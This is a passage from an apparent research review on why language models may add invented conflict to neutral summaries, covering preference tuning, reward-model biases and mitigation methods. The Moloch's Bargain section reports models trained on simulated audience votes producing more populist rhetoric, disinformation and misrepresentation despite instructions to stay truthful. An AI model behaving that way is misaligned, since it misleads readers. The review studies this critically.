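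To find out whether news in particular is responsible, researchers have to vary the amount of news in the training text. *Register Always Matters* (2025) trained separate models on single kinds of web text, including one on news alone. The news model performed far worse on standard tests than one trained on narrative text more generally, and a model trained on the full mixture did best. However, these tests measured accuracy, and no published experiment seems to have varied the news in pretraining and measured added conflict. Nah, Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on cable news transcripts, but they compared its output with the transcripts, not with the output of a GPT-2 that lacked this training.

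Another option is to train an existing model on more news. *Reading the News* (2026) describes a collection of 14.6 million Swedish articles, or 8.5 billion tokens, for continued pretraining. Researchers could have the model summarise the same neutral biographies before and after this training and compare the introduction rates. They would also need a control model trained on the same amount of extra Swedish text that isn't news, since any further training might change the summaries.

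A first test could take fairly little computing. Wettig and colleagues used about 360 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips to train 512 very small models on different mixtures of formats, in order to find the best mixture for two benchmarks. Models this small can't write usable summaries, but a researcher could compare the probabilities they assign to "Meyer broke with the university" and "Meyer left the university" after the same neutral text. If, across many such pairs, the wording that suggests conflict became relatively more probable as the share of news rose, that would be direct evidence for the hypothesis.

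## What preference tuning may contribute

Preference tuning can strengthen or weaken any habit a model learned from its training corpus. In theory, a preference for vivid prose too slight for raters to notice could make invented conflicts common, and an equally slight preference for calm prose could almost eliminate them. Experiments show that reward models, which score answers during training, can learn raters' stylistic preferences. The evidence is less clear on which preference prevails, and none of the experiments measured conflict added to neutral sources.

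### From choices to training

Developers collect pairs of answers to the same request, and raters pick the better answer in each pair. Developers then train a reward model, which scores answers numerically, to predict the raters' choices. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, since it could otherwise drift into strange text that the reward model overrates.

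The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual one, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

chance that raters choose A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A reward lead of 1 raises an answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent.

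The last step maximises the average reward minus beta times the distance from the starting model. Beta is a number that the developer chooses, and a larger one keeps the model closer to its starting point. The best possible solution has a simple form:

final probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ beta)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train on the pairs without a separate reward model, but the target solution is the same.

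### How a slight taste grows

Suppose a model summarises the biography of Lena Hartmann, the invented town planner. Five per cent of its summaries are vivid and show her clashing with the mayor, and the rest are plain. A vivid summary receives 0.2 more reward, so raters choose it over a plain one 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.2)), or 55 per cent, of the time, which is close to an even split.

With beta at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the vivid version by exp(0.2 ÷ 0.1), which is 7.4. The odds rise from 5 to 95, or 0.053, to 0.39, so the vivid version's share of the summaries rises from 5 to 28 per cent.

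If raters slightly prefer the calm version instead, choosing the vivid one 45 per cent of the time, training divides the vivid version's odds by 7.4, and its share falls from 5 to 0.7 per cent. The table shows how much the result depends on beta.

| Beta | Vivid share if 55% of choices favour vivid | Vivid share if 55% of choices favour calm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 1.9% |
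| 0.1 | 28.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 74.2% | 0.1% |

A small preference can grow this much because the reward model averages thousands of noisy choices into a steady 0.2 lead for the vivid version, and training then acts on that lead in every summary. The penalty keeps the model from writing the vivid version every time. At a beta of 0.1, always writing it would bring 0.2 more reward than never writing it, but the penalty would be 0.3.

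A preference this small is also hard to detect. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so researchers could easily conclude that raters have no preference. Reliably detecting a 55 per cent preference takes about 800 comparisons.

Invented conflict is an error as well as a matter of style, and raters who catch it can reverse the result. Suppose they reject the vivid summary whenever they notice that the biography doesn't support it, and otherwise choose it 55 per cent of the time. Noticing in one comparison in eleven would be enough to cancel their preference for it. If they noticed in one in five, they would choose the vivid version 44 per cent of the time overall, and training would reduce its share to about 0.5 per cent. Whether raters have the source and read it may therefore matter more than which style they enjoy.

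These calculations are for an ideal case. Real training stops before it reaches the best solution, and a reward model's scores for vividness will differ from one request to the next.

### Stylistic biases in reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues found a real preference even slighter than the invented one. They examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4 per cent of the time. The figure was 65.5 per cent for structured answers, such as lists, when the other answer was unstructured.

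The researchers then tested four reward models trained on that collection, along with three commercial language models acting as judges. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness) and asked three people to compare each pair. The models favoured the structured version 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 per cent. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half the cases. Averaged over the five features, more of a feature correlated with higher reward model scores (0.36) but slightly lower human approval (−0.12).

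This is good experimental evidence that reward models can exaggerate or misjudge a stylistic preference. Extending it to conflict is conjecture, since none of the five features is vividness or drama. Vagueness is the closest, because a phrase such as "faced many challenges" is both vague and dramatic, and a reward model that overrates vague claims might overrate it.

Biases can also change direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, with each correct answer in a short and a long version. An older reward model favoured long answers, as earlier research would predict. Several newer ones penalised them, sometimes so heavily that a short wrong answer scored higher than a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and had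 apparently overcorrected. Trying to remove a preference for drama could likewise produce a model that penalises summaries for reporting a real dispute.

All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a hedge to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), tuned models are therefore likely to replace hedged answers with confident ones, whether or not the confident answers are right. The same pressure could harden claims in summaries by removing hedges. However, Fein and colleagues used questions with known answers, and a hedge in a source document is different from a model's doubt about its own answer.

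Telling raters to ignore style may not stop it from influencing them. The raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a collection of human judgments, were told to focus on substance, and only 5.9 per cent of their written reasons mentioned style. That is encouraging, but people can't always say what swayed them, and a tendency to choose one style 55 per cent of the time could affect their ratings without appearing in their reasons. Written instructions may also fall short when a model does the rating. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma chose between answers using a constitution, a set of written principles that explicitly discouraged flattery. The reward that the researchers fitted to its choices still gave flattery a positive weight.

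### What raters seem to like

The largest body of evidence on tone comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025) used a Google model to classify the tone of the answers and compared it with the votes. They found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. They lost even to very negative answers, which won 54 per cent of the votes, though the researchers suggest that many of those votes came from users who had asked the chatbot to insult them.

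This result suggests that voters like a friendly tone, and rewarding that tone would not obviously train a model to invent conflict. It does not show that voters favour vivid writing in general, because the classifier had instructions to judge only the chatbot's manner and to ignore how negative the subject was. A cheerful summary of a lawsuit would count as positive and a dry one as neutral, although both describe the same conflict. The votes are also observational, so cheerful models may win because they give better answers.

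*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored single tokens as answers and found that reward models also rate positive words higher than negative ones. However, the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, so a positive word was usually the better answer. Raters also differ in what they prefer. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three sets of human judgments and found a preference for polite answers in two but not in the third, which came from a chatbot arena. A model's tendency toward calm or dramatic writing could therefore depend on whose judgments the developer used.

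### Conflict before and after tuning

Preference tuning is an obvious possible cause of the happy endings in models' stories. The best test is to compare versions of one model saved at different stages of training, as Li and colleagues did with OLMo's continuations of *New Yorker* stories. The table gives the share of sentences whose main emotion fell into each group, where "conflict" means anger, annoyance, disapproval or disgust.

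| Version | Conflict | Surprise and curiosity | Warmth | Sadness | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 20.0% | 21.0% | 6.4% | 8.6% | 28.7% |
| After pretraining | 46.7% | 32.5% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 13.2% |
| After training on example answers | 10.6% | 26.0% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 35.0% |
| After preference tuning | 8.4% | 13.6% | 5.7% | 11.0% | 43.1% |
| Finished model | 7.7% | 13.0% | 5.6% | 10.9% | 45.1% |

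Conflict fell by 39 points in total, 36 of them before preference tuning began. Preference tuning lowered it by only about 2 points. It had a much larger effect on surprise and curiosity, which it cut almost in half.

The large early drop is hard to interpret because the pretrained model received only the beginning of the story, whereas the later versions were also told to finish it in the same style. The pretrained model's sentences averaged about 41 words, compared with 16 for the human writers, which suggests that much of its text was rambling. Its 46.7 per cent may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary prose. The later versions all received the same instruction, so the comparison between them is more reliable.

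That comparison gives little evidence that tuning made the stories happier. During preference tuning, warmth rose by about 1 point, sadness by 2 and neutral sentences by 8. The stories became flatter, with slightly less anger. Counting emotions by sentence could still miss a happy ending, which may take only a line or two. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* similarly reported a loss of emotional wording in summaries. Both results are evidence that preference tuning doesn't add drama, but they measure emotion rather than conflict.

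### Rare examples, common habits

A very common habit in a model's output can be associated with only a small part of its tuning data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by asking four models from different developers to write a story, with no further guidance. Eleven stock words, such as "Elias", "keeper" and "clockmaker", accounted for much of the similarity among the stories. At least one of these words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories, and over half of the stories had a lighthouse.

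The researchers then searched the tuning data for OLMo 3, one of the few models with public training data. Only 3,053 of its 78,958 stories, or about 4 per cent, contained any of the eleven words. The share rose from 3.0 per cent in the example answers to 8.0 per cent in the preference data and 10.9 per cent in the data for the final stage.

This looks like the invented case, in which a 5 per cent share grows to 28, but the resemblance doesn't prove that the same process was at work. Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain a model without the lighthouse stories, and three of the four models came from companies that keep their data private. They suggest that training steers models away from the many stories in the data that contain adult content or copyrighted characters, which leaves lighthouse keepers as a safe choice. If that is right, conflict could disappear from stories as a side effect,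 even if no rater objected to it. The settings are certainly peaceful, but both the suggested explanation and this possible effect on conflict are conjecture.

### Narrative structure as a reward

A developer could also reward drama on purpose, but this is not yet standard practice. A survey by Liu and colleagues found that research on story generation relies almost entirely on prompting and has no established method of reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a higher reward.

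Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026), in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, used a reward based on the literary scholar Tzvetan Todorov's theory that a story has five stages: an initial balance, a disruption, a character's recognition of the disruption, an attempt to repair it, and a new balance. A text starts with one point and gains one for each stage it contains, up to a maximum of 5, but a text without a disruption scores 1 regardless of its other stages.

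By that rule, the plain biography of Hartmann would probably score 1. A summary could score higher if it added that the mayor blocked her plan, which supplies a disruption, and that she then campaigned for the tram until it opened. Training a model to summarise biographies with this reward would strongly encourage it to invent such disruptions.

The researchers had three small models rewrite the endings of five-sentence stories after someone had changed an event near the beginning, a task that requires invention. One language model supplied the rewards, and another scored the results.

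| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.35 | 4.73 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 4.55 | 4.89 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 4.33 | 4.90 |

Endings by human writers scored 4.72, so all three models finished slightly above them. The stories also became more logical and coherent, and a reader who did not know which model had written them preferred the trained Llama's version to that of a Llama trained on human endings in 72 per cent of cases. (The reader was one of the paper's authors.)

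The experiment shows that training can teach narrative structure, but a disruption need not be a conflict. In one of the stories, a boy goes to buy a bicycle and forgets his money, a problem without an opponent. A reward like this one would encourage narrative inflation in general, and would encourage conflict only when a quarrel was the easiest disruption to write.

*StoryAlign* (2026) uses a different method to improve fiction. It trains a reward model to prefer each human story to a rewrite that a language model deliberately weakened. Some rewrites changed the characters' motives or broke the chain of cause and effect. If human fiction contains more conflict than generated fiction, as Li and colleagues' figures suggest, training on such a reward might restore some of that conflict. That would improve a short story, but the reward would be a poor choice for summaries.

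### Competing for an audience

The strongest experimental evidence that training can increase drama comes from models that competed for attention. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each text.

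El and Zou trained models to imitate the winning versions and, in a second method, also to predict the audience's comments. Each trained model then competed against the same model without this training on 1,024 new sources per task, and GPT-4o checked the texts for harmful content. The gains below are percentage points above an even split of the votes.

| Model and method | Gain in votes | Populist campaign statements | Gain in engagement | Posts with disinformation |
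|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winners only | 2.4 | 26.7% → 30.0% | 5.4 | 1.7% → 4.0% |
| Qwen, winners and comments | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Llama, winners only | 4.2 | 23.0% → 24.5% | 2.8 | 7.8% → 6.6% |
| Llama, winners and comments | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Populism is the closest of these measures to a conflict frame because it sets the people against an enemy. In one example, a statement generated before training described a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". The statement generated after training expressed opposition to "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", which adds an opponent. A coder would answer "yes" to the disagreement question for the second version and probably "no" for the first.

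Populism rose in all four runs, but only by 1.4 to 3.3 points, and with about 1,000 statements per run, some of that increase could be due to chance. The increases also don't show how much conflict the models invented. Candidates' biographies often include attacks on the other side, so a trained model may have repeated an attack from the biography that the untrained model had left out. Such attacks are also normal in campaign statements, and about a quarter of the statements were populist before any training.

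El and Zou's abstract pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with a 12.5 per cent increase in populist rhetoric, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen, whose gain in votes in that run was 2.4 points. The reported 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media is correctly paired with a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement. That increase is a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts, and Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. In the printed example, a post gives the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article's figure is at least 78, which is an error but does not add conflict.

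People confirmed the simulated audience's preference only for sales pitches, where they chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). Misrepresentation in the sales pitches rose even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful, but it remained below 3 per cent. The experiment therefore supports the limited claim that training on an audience's choices can make political writing somewhat more combative even when the instructions ask for accuracy.

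### Clicks and ratings

News organisations have long suspected that bad news attracts readers. Talaga and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Robertson and others, which found that negative words in headlines increase the share of people who click. The study used experiments by Upworthy, a website that showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story, so the difference in clicks came from the headline.

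Talaga and colleagues found the opposite pattern on Facebook, where negative posts drew fewer reactions and comments in six countries. The gap was widest in politics, where negative posts drew about 17 per cent fewer reactions and 18 per cent fewer comments than other political posts. They estimate that negative posts account for only 10 to 13 per cent of all engagement with these organisations.

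The two findings are compatible. The Upworthy experiments changed the wording and kept the event, while the Facebook study compared posts about different events and could not establish a cause. They also measured different behaviour, and a person might open a story about a fatal fire out of concern but still not want to press "like". The Upworthy result is more relevant to a model that rewrites a given article, because the model also controls the wording but not the event. Neither study separated conflict from other bad news.

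A rater's choice differs from both a click and a reaction. People click before they have read the text, so a headline like "Meyer breaks with university" can attract clicks by making them wonder what happened, even if the text never explains it. A rater comparing two summaries has already read both and may see an unexplained quarrel as a flaw. The click experiments are therefore weak evidence about what preference tuning teaches an assistant, though they matter a good deal for any system tuned to attract readers.

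Tuning on clicks would plausibly lead a model to use more combative verbs than tuning on careful ratings would, but no published experiment seems to have compared the two on neutral articles. Companies don't always reveal which they use. Google's statement that its generated headlines in Discover do well for "user satisfaction" could refer to clicks, ratings or something else.

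## Ways to reduce added conflict

A faithful summary adds no conflict and keeps any conflict in its source. Neutral wording can erase a real dispute. For example, summarizing "Residents accused the mayor of hiding the cost" as "Residents and the mayor discussed the cost" removes the accusation. A test of any method should therefore report both how often summaries add conflict and how often they remove it. No published test seems to report both. Researchers have instead measured sentiment, emotional wording and moral framing, which provide only indirect evidence about conflict.

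### Asking for a neutral summary

The easiest method is to add an instruction to the prompt. Alessa and colleagues told three small models to act as unbiased summarisers, preserve the original sentiment and cover the middle of the text. For CNN and NPR interviews, the share of summaries whose sentiment label differed from the source's fell by about 1 percentage point in each model (from 21.9 to 21.0 per cent for Llama-3-8B, for example).

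On Amazon reviews, the same instruction lowered the share of changed labels from 34.5 to 25.5 per cent for Phi-3-mini but raised it from 14.9 to 24.0 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. Because the effect can differ between models, anyone who relies on such an instruction needs to test it on the model they use.

Four more elaborate prompts did no better overall. The model had to describe the beginning, middle and end before summarising, fill in a blank for each part, imagine how bias might distort a draft, or criticise a draft and rewrite it. On reviews, Llama-3-8B scored between 14.7 and 15.3 per cent with each of the five prompts, slightly worse than its 14.5 per cent without them.

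### Changing the text or the choice of words

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 methods, 15 for summaries and three for fact-checking. Five of the summary methods are the prompts above. Of the other ten, two summarise parts of the source separately and combine the results, two reorder the source, and six intervene while the model chooses each word. The table gives the share of sentiment labels that changed for Llama-3-8B with some of the 15 summary methods.

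| Method | What it changes | Interviews | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| Neutrality prompt | The instruction | 21.0% | 15.2% |
| Weighted summaries | Each third of the source gets an equal share of the length | 26.6% | 15.1% |
| Shuffling | The source's sentences appear in random order | 27.0% | 21.2% |
| Weighted token decoding | Negative words become less probable | 24.9% | 13.6% |
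| Mirostat decoding | The randomness of word choice adjusts as the model writes | 31.3% | 13.8% |

On interviews, all ten methods that go beyond prompting increased the share of changed labels in all three models. They did better on reviews, mostly because all of them helped Phi-3-mini, which had the most room to improve. Many of these methods aim for even coverage of the source rather than sentiment, so a poor result on sentiment doesn't mean they failed at their own task.

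Alessa and colleagues single out weighted token decoding as the most effective method for sentiment, but it gained only 0.9 points on reviews and made interviews worse. This may be because the method multiplies the probability of each negative word by 0.3 regardless of the source, so it suppresses "criticised" just as strongly when someone really did criticise something. For example, if a model would choose "criticised" 60 per cent of the time and "discussed" 40 per cent, the weights become 0.18 and 0.40, and "criticised" falls to 31 per cent.

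Self-debias decoding could target conflict more directly. At each step, the model also predicts the next word after a short text that names the unwanted quality, and the method reduces any word that this text makes more probable:

multiplier = exp(10 × (normal probability − probability after the unwanted text))

A word whose probability rises from 10 to 25 per cent when added text names an unwanted quality gets a multiplier of 0.22. A developer could name "invented quarrels" as that quality, but the text would probably also make words for real quarrels more likely, so the method would suppress both. Alessa and colleagues used the method against biased framing, and on interviews it increased label changes by 3.6 to 5.1 points.

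### Training models to neutralise partisan news

Earlier researchers tried to train a model to be neutral. In *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) collected 3,564 sets of articles from AllSides, a website that shows how left-wing, centrist and right-wing American outlets cover the same event. Each set came with a neutral summary by an expert. The researchers fine-tuned BART, a small language model, to produce the expert's summary from the three articles. Their best version wrote a neutral headline before the summary.

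They measured emotional wording with a program that discards every word that also appears in the expert's summary, keeps the remaining words with clearly positive or negative valence, and adds up how arousing those words are. Discarding the expert's words makes sense because a neutral report of a riot has to mention the riot. But the program doesn't divide by length, so longer texts tend to score higher. The source articles scored 10.40 and the best model's summaries scored 2.53. In a test on 50 pairs of summaries, people from outside the United States agreed with the program 80 per cent of the time about which summary in a pair was more biased.

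The calmer summaries were sometimes less faithful to the source. Writing the headline first lowered the emotional score from 2.85 to 2.53, but a separate score for faithfulness fell from 58.5 to 46.0 per cent. In one example, the articles describe Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee demanding documents from people close to Donald Trump, in an investigation of possible obstruction of justice. The model's summary left out the Democrats and the investigation, which removed most of the conflict, but it also wrongly attributed the request to the House intelligence committee.

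Lee and colleagues also found a clear case of a model intensifying a dispute. A source reported that Trump had attacked a "phony" BuzzFeed story. A version of BART that other researchers had trained to combine several articles added a tweet that was not in the source, accusing "the fake news media" of "working overtime" to make the story look true. Lee and colleagues rightly concluded that preventing false statements is part of preventing biased framing.

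A year later, Bang, Lee and Fung (2023), in *Mitigating Framing Bias with Polarity Minimization Loss*, gave the model a second task. As well as writing the neutral summary, it had to produce the right-wing article from the left-wing one and the reverse. Training minimised a weighted sum of the two errors:

total error = error on the neutral summary + λ × error on converting between the two sides

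The idea is that a model that can convert in both directions has to learn what the articles share. λ sets the weight of the second task, and values of 0.7 to 1 generally worked best. Training in both directions lowered the emotional score from 2.53 to 1.78, while training in only one gave 2.33 or 2.47, depending on the direction. Human judges found the new summaries less biased than the old model's in 53 per cent of comparisons and equally biased in 23 per cent.

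Bang and colleagues illustrate their best model with headlines about Trump's 2020 visit to a church in Washington. The left-wing and centrist headlines mention tear gas and protesters. The expert's neutral headline is "Controversy Surrounds Trump Church Visit, Dispersal of Protesters", while the model's is "Trump Visits Church Burned in George Floyd Protests". Bang and colleagues present the model's headline as a success because it uses "protests" rather than "riots". Judged by fidelity, however, the model removed a conflict. It left out the tear gas and the controversy, and kept the fire, which only the right-wing headline mentions.

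Later work has used larger models on much the same material. *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) applies Llama-2 to sets of three articles, guided by a graph of how their events are related, and notes that the NeuS collection was still the only one available for neutralised summaries. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) instead aims to summarise perspectives without bias, which at least keeps the perspectives in the summary. The reliance on one collection of American political news seriously limits how far this work applies to the question here, because neutral biographies and reports have no opposing articles to reconcile.

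### Keeping the words that carry a judgment

Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah address the opposite problem, summaries that tone down the source, in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*. They argue that journalists deliberately choose or quote morally charged words, and that a summary should keep them. In their example, a news agency quotes environmental groups' harsh verdict on an American climate plan. The summary "The NGOs criticized the US plan" is accurate and preserves the disagreement, but doesn't convey how strongly the groups felt.

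They used 400 news articles in which people had marked each event as morally charged or neutral. About 21 per cent of the 45,000 events were charged. Llama-3-70B, Command R+ and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek R1 summarised the articles in at most 200 words, using five methods:

- a plain request for a summary;
- a request to preserve the author's moral framing;
- the same request, with an instruction to list the morally charged words first and then keep as many as possible;
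- the same request, with a list of the words that human annotators had marked;
- the same request, with a list from a classifier, a version of Llama-3-8B trained on the annotators' labels.

The classifier's F1 score was only 47, but the large models scored just 22 to 24 when they had to find the words themselves.

People judged Llama-3-70B's summaries of 60 articles that the classifier had not seen in training. In one test, 62 crowd workers highlighted the morally framed passages in an article and rated from 1 to 5 how well each summary preserved them. In another, eight media and communication researchers rated the summaries of 24 articles on a 1-to-5 scale and explained their preferences. The articles contained an average of 19 charged words.

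| Method | Charged words kept | Crowd rating | Expert rating | Expert comments about added framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5.9 | 3.15 | 2.83 | 2.6% |
| Request to preserve framing | 6.5 | 3.22 | 3.46 | 14.3% |
| Model lists the words | 7.3 | 3.20 | 3.67 | 23.4% |
| Annotators' list | 10.0 | 3.33 | 3.71 | 16.7% |
| Classifier's list | 8.8 | 3.40 | 3.96 | 2.4% |

The crowd rated summaries based on either supplied list significantly higher than the rest, although the gain over a plain request was at most a quarter of a point. The experts saw a larger difference, with 57.9 per cent of their comments on the plain summaries concerning lost moral framing, compared with 2.4 per cent of those on the classifier-based summaries. Automatic scores for general quality were about the same for every method except the bare request to preserve framing, which scored slightly lower.

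The last column matters most for added conflict. When Liscio and colleagues asked a model to preserve moral framing without telling it which words were moral, it sometimes put moral language into neutral passages. One summary called a development "a blow for the Trump campaign", although the article did not. In another, the model took "regrettable" and "negative" from a protester's sentence and quoted them separately.

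Those percentages are shares of comments, not introduction rates, and they rest on few cases, about 1 comment in 38 for the plain request, 11 in 47 when the model listed the words, and 1 in 41 for the classifier. In all the methods except the plain request, the model was also told that it was "a moral expert", which may have encouraged moralising. But the classifier's summaries were written under the same instruction and drew only one such comment, so an accurate enough list of words seems to protect against moralising.

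Models can use quotations to keep strong language without adopting it. The articles averaged 4.3 quotations each, compared with 1.2 in the plain summaries and 3.4 in the classifier's summaries. A quotation shows readers who made the judgment, if the model copies it correctly.

A second experiment measured how much information about framing a neutral summary can lose. In *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025), GPT-4o classified how news articles presented people and organisations: as protagonists, antagonists or innocent parties. It was right 93 per cent of the time from the full article and 95 per cent from a summary written to preserve the framing, but only 69 per cent from a neutral summary. The experiment tested how articles portray people and organisations, which is different from conflict. Some of the loss may be desirable if the summary dropped only the reporter's opinion.

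### Checking claims and tuning on faithful pairs

A more direct method is to check every claim of opposition in a summary against the source. A program or a second model lists each statement that someone disagreed, objected, attacked or resisted, then looks for a passage that supports it. Lee and colleagues used a similar faithfulness score, in which a program turns the summary into questions and answers them from both the summary and the source. If a summary of Lena Hartmann's biography mentions "the mayor's objections", the question "Who objected to the tram?" can be answered from the summary but not from the source.

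Such a check can also delete real disputes. Suppose a checker catches 80 per cent of the invented disputes and wrongly deletes 5 per cent of the real ones. An introduction rate of 5 per cent would fall to 1 per cent, and a removal rate of 30 per cent would rise to 33.5 per cent. That is probably worthwhile, but no published study seems to have measured either effect for conflict.

The simplest way to build the same habit into the model is to fine-tune it on sources paired with careful summaries. Pastorino and Moosavi found less framing in summaries from models fine-tuned on BBC sentences, so this kind of training can probably change the habit. But it doesn't guarantee attribution. One of Lee and colleagues' fine-tuned models copied a right-wing article's judgment that the Russia investigation was "a waste of time and taxpayer money" and presented it as fact.

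Preference tuning could use pairs of summaries that differ only in whether they include a particular quarrel. The rejected summary would add a quarrel that the source lacks in some pairs and omit one that the source reports in others. The training data needs both kinds of pairs, because with only the first kind the model could learn that less conflict is always better.

### What developers ask of their models

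Developers' published aims for model behaviour include objectivity. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI made an objective point of view the default and asked models to describe significant views fairly, with appropriate weight. OpenAI has revised the document several times since. In its constitution for Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to give balanced information on contested questions and to use neutral terms rather than loaded ones.

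These are sensible aims for a question about abortion or immigration, but they don't quite fit a summary. A model that looks for significant views on Hartmann's tram line might add an opponent whom the biography never mentions. A balanced summary should give the views in the source their due weight. The documents also describe intentions, which aren't evidence of how the models behave. The tests of neutrality prompts did measure behavior, although only in small models from 2024, and their results give little reason to assume that stating an aim achieves it.

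### What readers notice

Readers can't reliably spot added conflict on their own. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, a University of Delaware study, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite a news article about American emergency managers who no longer counted on federal disaster aid. The four rewrites combined a neutral or extreme tone with balanced or one-sided framing. Three political scientists helped choose the article by rating rewrites of three candidates. The researchers recruited 225 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site, and 45 read each version, including the original.

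Extreme wording changed how people felt. On a scale from 1 to 5, disgust averaged 2.62 for the original and 3.36 for both extreme versions. Anxiety rose from 2.84 to 3.53 for the extreme one-sided version. Ratings of bias varied little, from 4.80 for the neutral balanced version to 5.36 for the extreme balanced one on a scale from 1 to 7, and no two versions differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

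The study tested tone and framing but did not isolate conflict. It also used a single article, and some participants may not have read it carefully. Khatiwada and colleagues discarded 115 of the 225 sets of written answers because the answers were off topic, copied, too short or apparently generated by AI, but they kept those participants' ratings.

A label disclosing the use of a language model may not solve the problem either. The paper's abstract says disclosure modestly improved trust, but the paper's results show that trust fell by about 0.26 points. That drop is hard to attribute to the label, since participants also saw the original article before rating again.

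A prompt that asks for balance can add conflict. The prompt for the neutral balanced version required at least two clearly distinct perspectives, such as "government and critics". The article on disaster aid may well have had both, but the same prompt would require the model to invent critics if the source had none.

### Checking one summary by hand

A person can apply the claim-by-claim check without any software. This invented report contains a real but mild disagreement:

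> Altenried's council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street pool for repairs from May to September. Seven members voted for the closure and two against. Eva Lindner, who voted against, said the town should wait until autumn because the swimming club trains there in summer. The town engineer, Paul Roth, said the roof was no longer safe. The club's chair, Nina Vogel, said the club would train in a neighbouring town. Roth will retire in June.

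Here is an invented summary that inflates it:

> A bitter row has erupted over Altenried's pool, where the roof is no longer safe. The council forced through a summer closure, leaving the swimming club with nowhere to train. Eva Lindner, hoping to win over the club's members, attacked the plan. Under pressure, engineer Paul Roth will step down in June.

The checker marks every statement of disagreement, motive or consequence, and every claim the source attributes to someone, then looks for support for each.

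| Statement | Type | Support in the source | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A bitter row has erupted" | Disagreement | Two members voted against; nothing suggests bitterness | Give the vote |
| "the roof is no longer safe" | Attributed claim | Roth said so | Attribute it to Roth |
| "forced through" | Disagreement | A vote of seven to two | Write "voted to close" |
| "leaving the swimming club with nowhere to train" | Consequence | Vogel said it would train elsewhere | Delete |
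| "hoping to win over the club's members" | Motive | None; Lindner gave a different reason | Replace with Lindner's stated reason |
| "attacked the plan" | Disagreement | Lindner voted against it and wanted to wait | Write "voted against" |
| "Under pressure" | Motive | None; Roth is retiring | Delete, and drop the retirement as a minor detail |

The corrected summary is shorter:

> Altenried's council voted seven to two to close the Mill Street pool for repairs from May to September. Paul Roth, the town engineer, said the roof was no longer safe. Eva Lindner, who voted against, wanted to wait until autumn because the swimming club trains there in summer.

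The inflated version would not count toward the introduction rate, because the report already contains a disagreement. The check detects the inflation because it is applied to each statement separately.

The checker then rereads the report for disputes missing from the corrected summary and finds none. If the checker had deleted Lindner's objection along with the "bitter row," the summary would have been calmer, but readers would not have learned why anyone voted against the closure.
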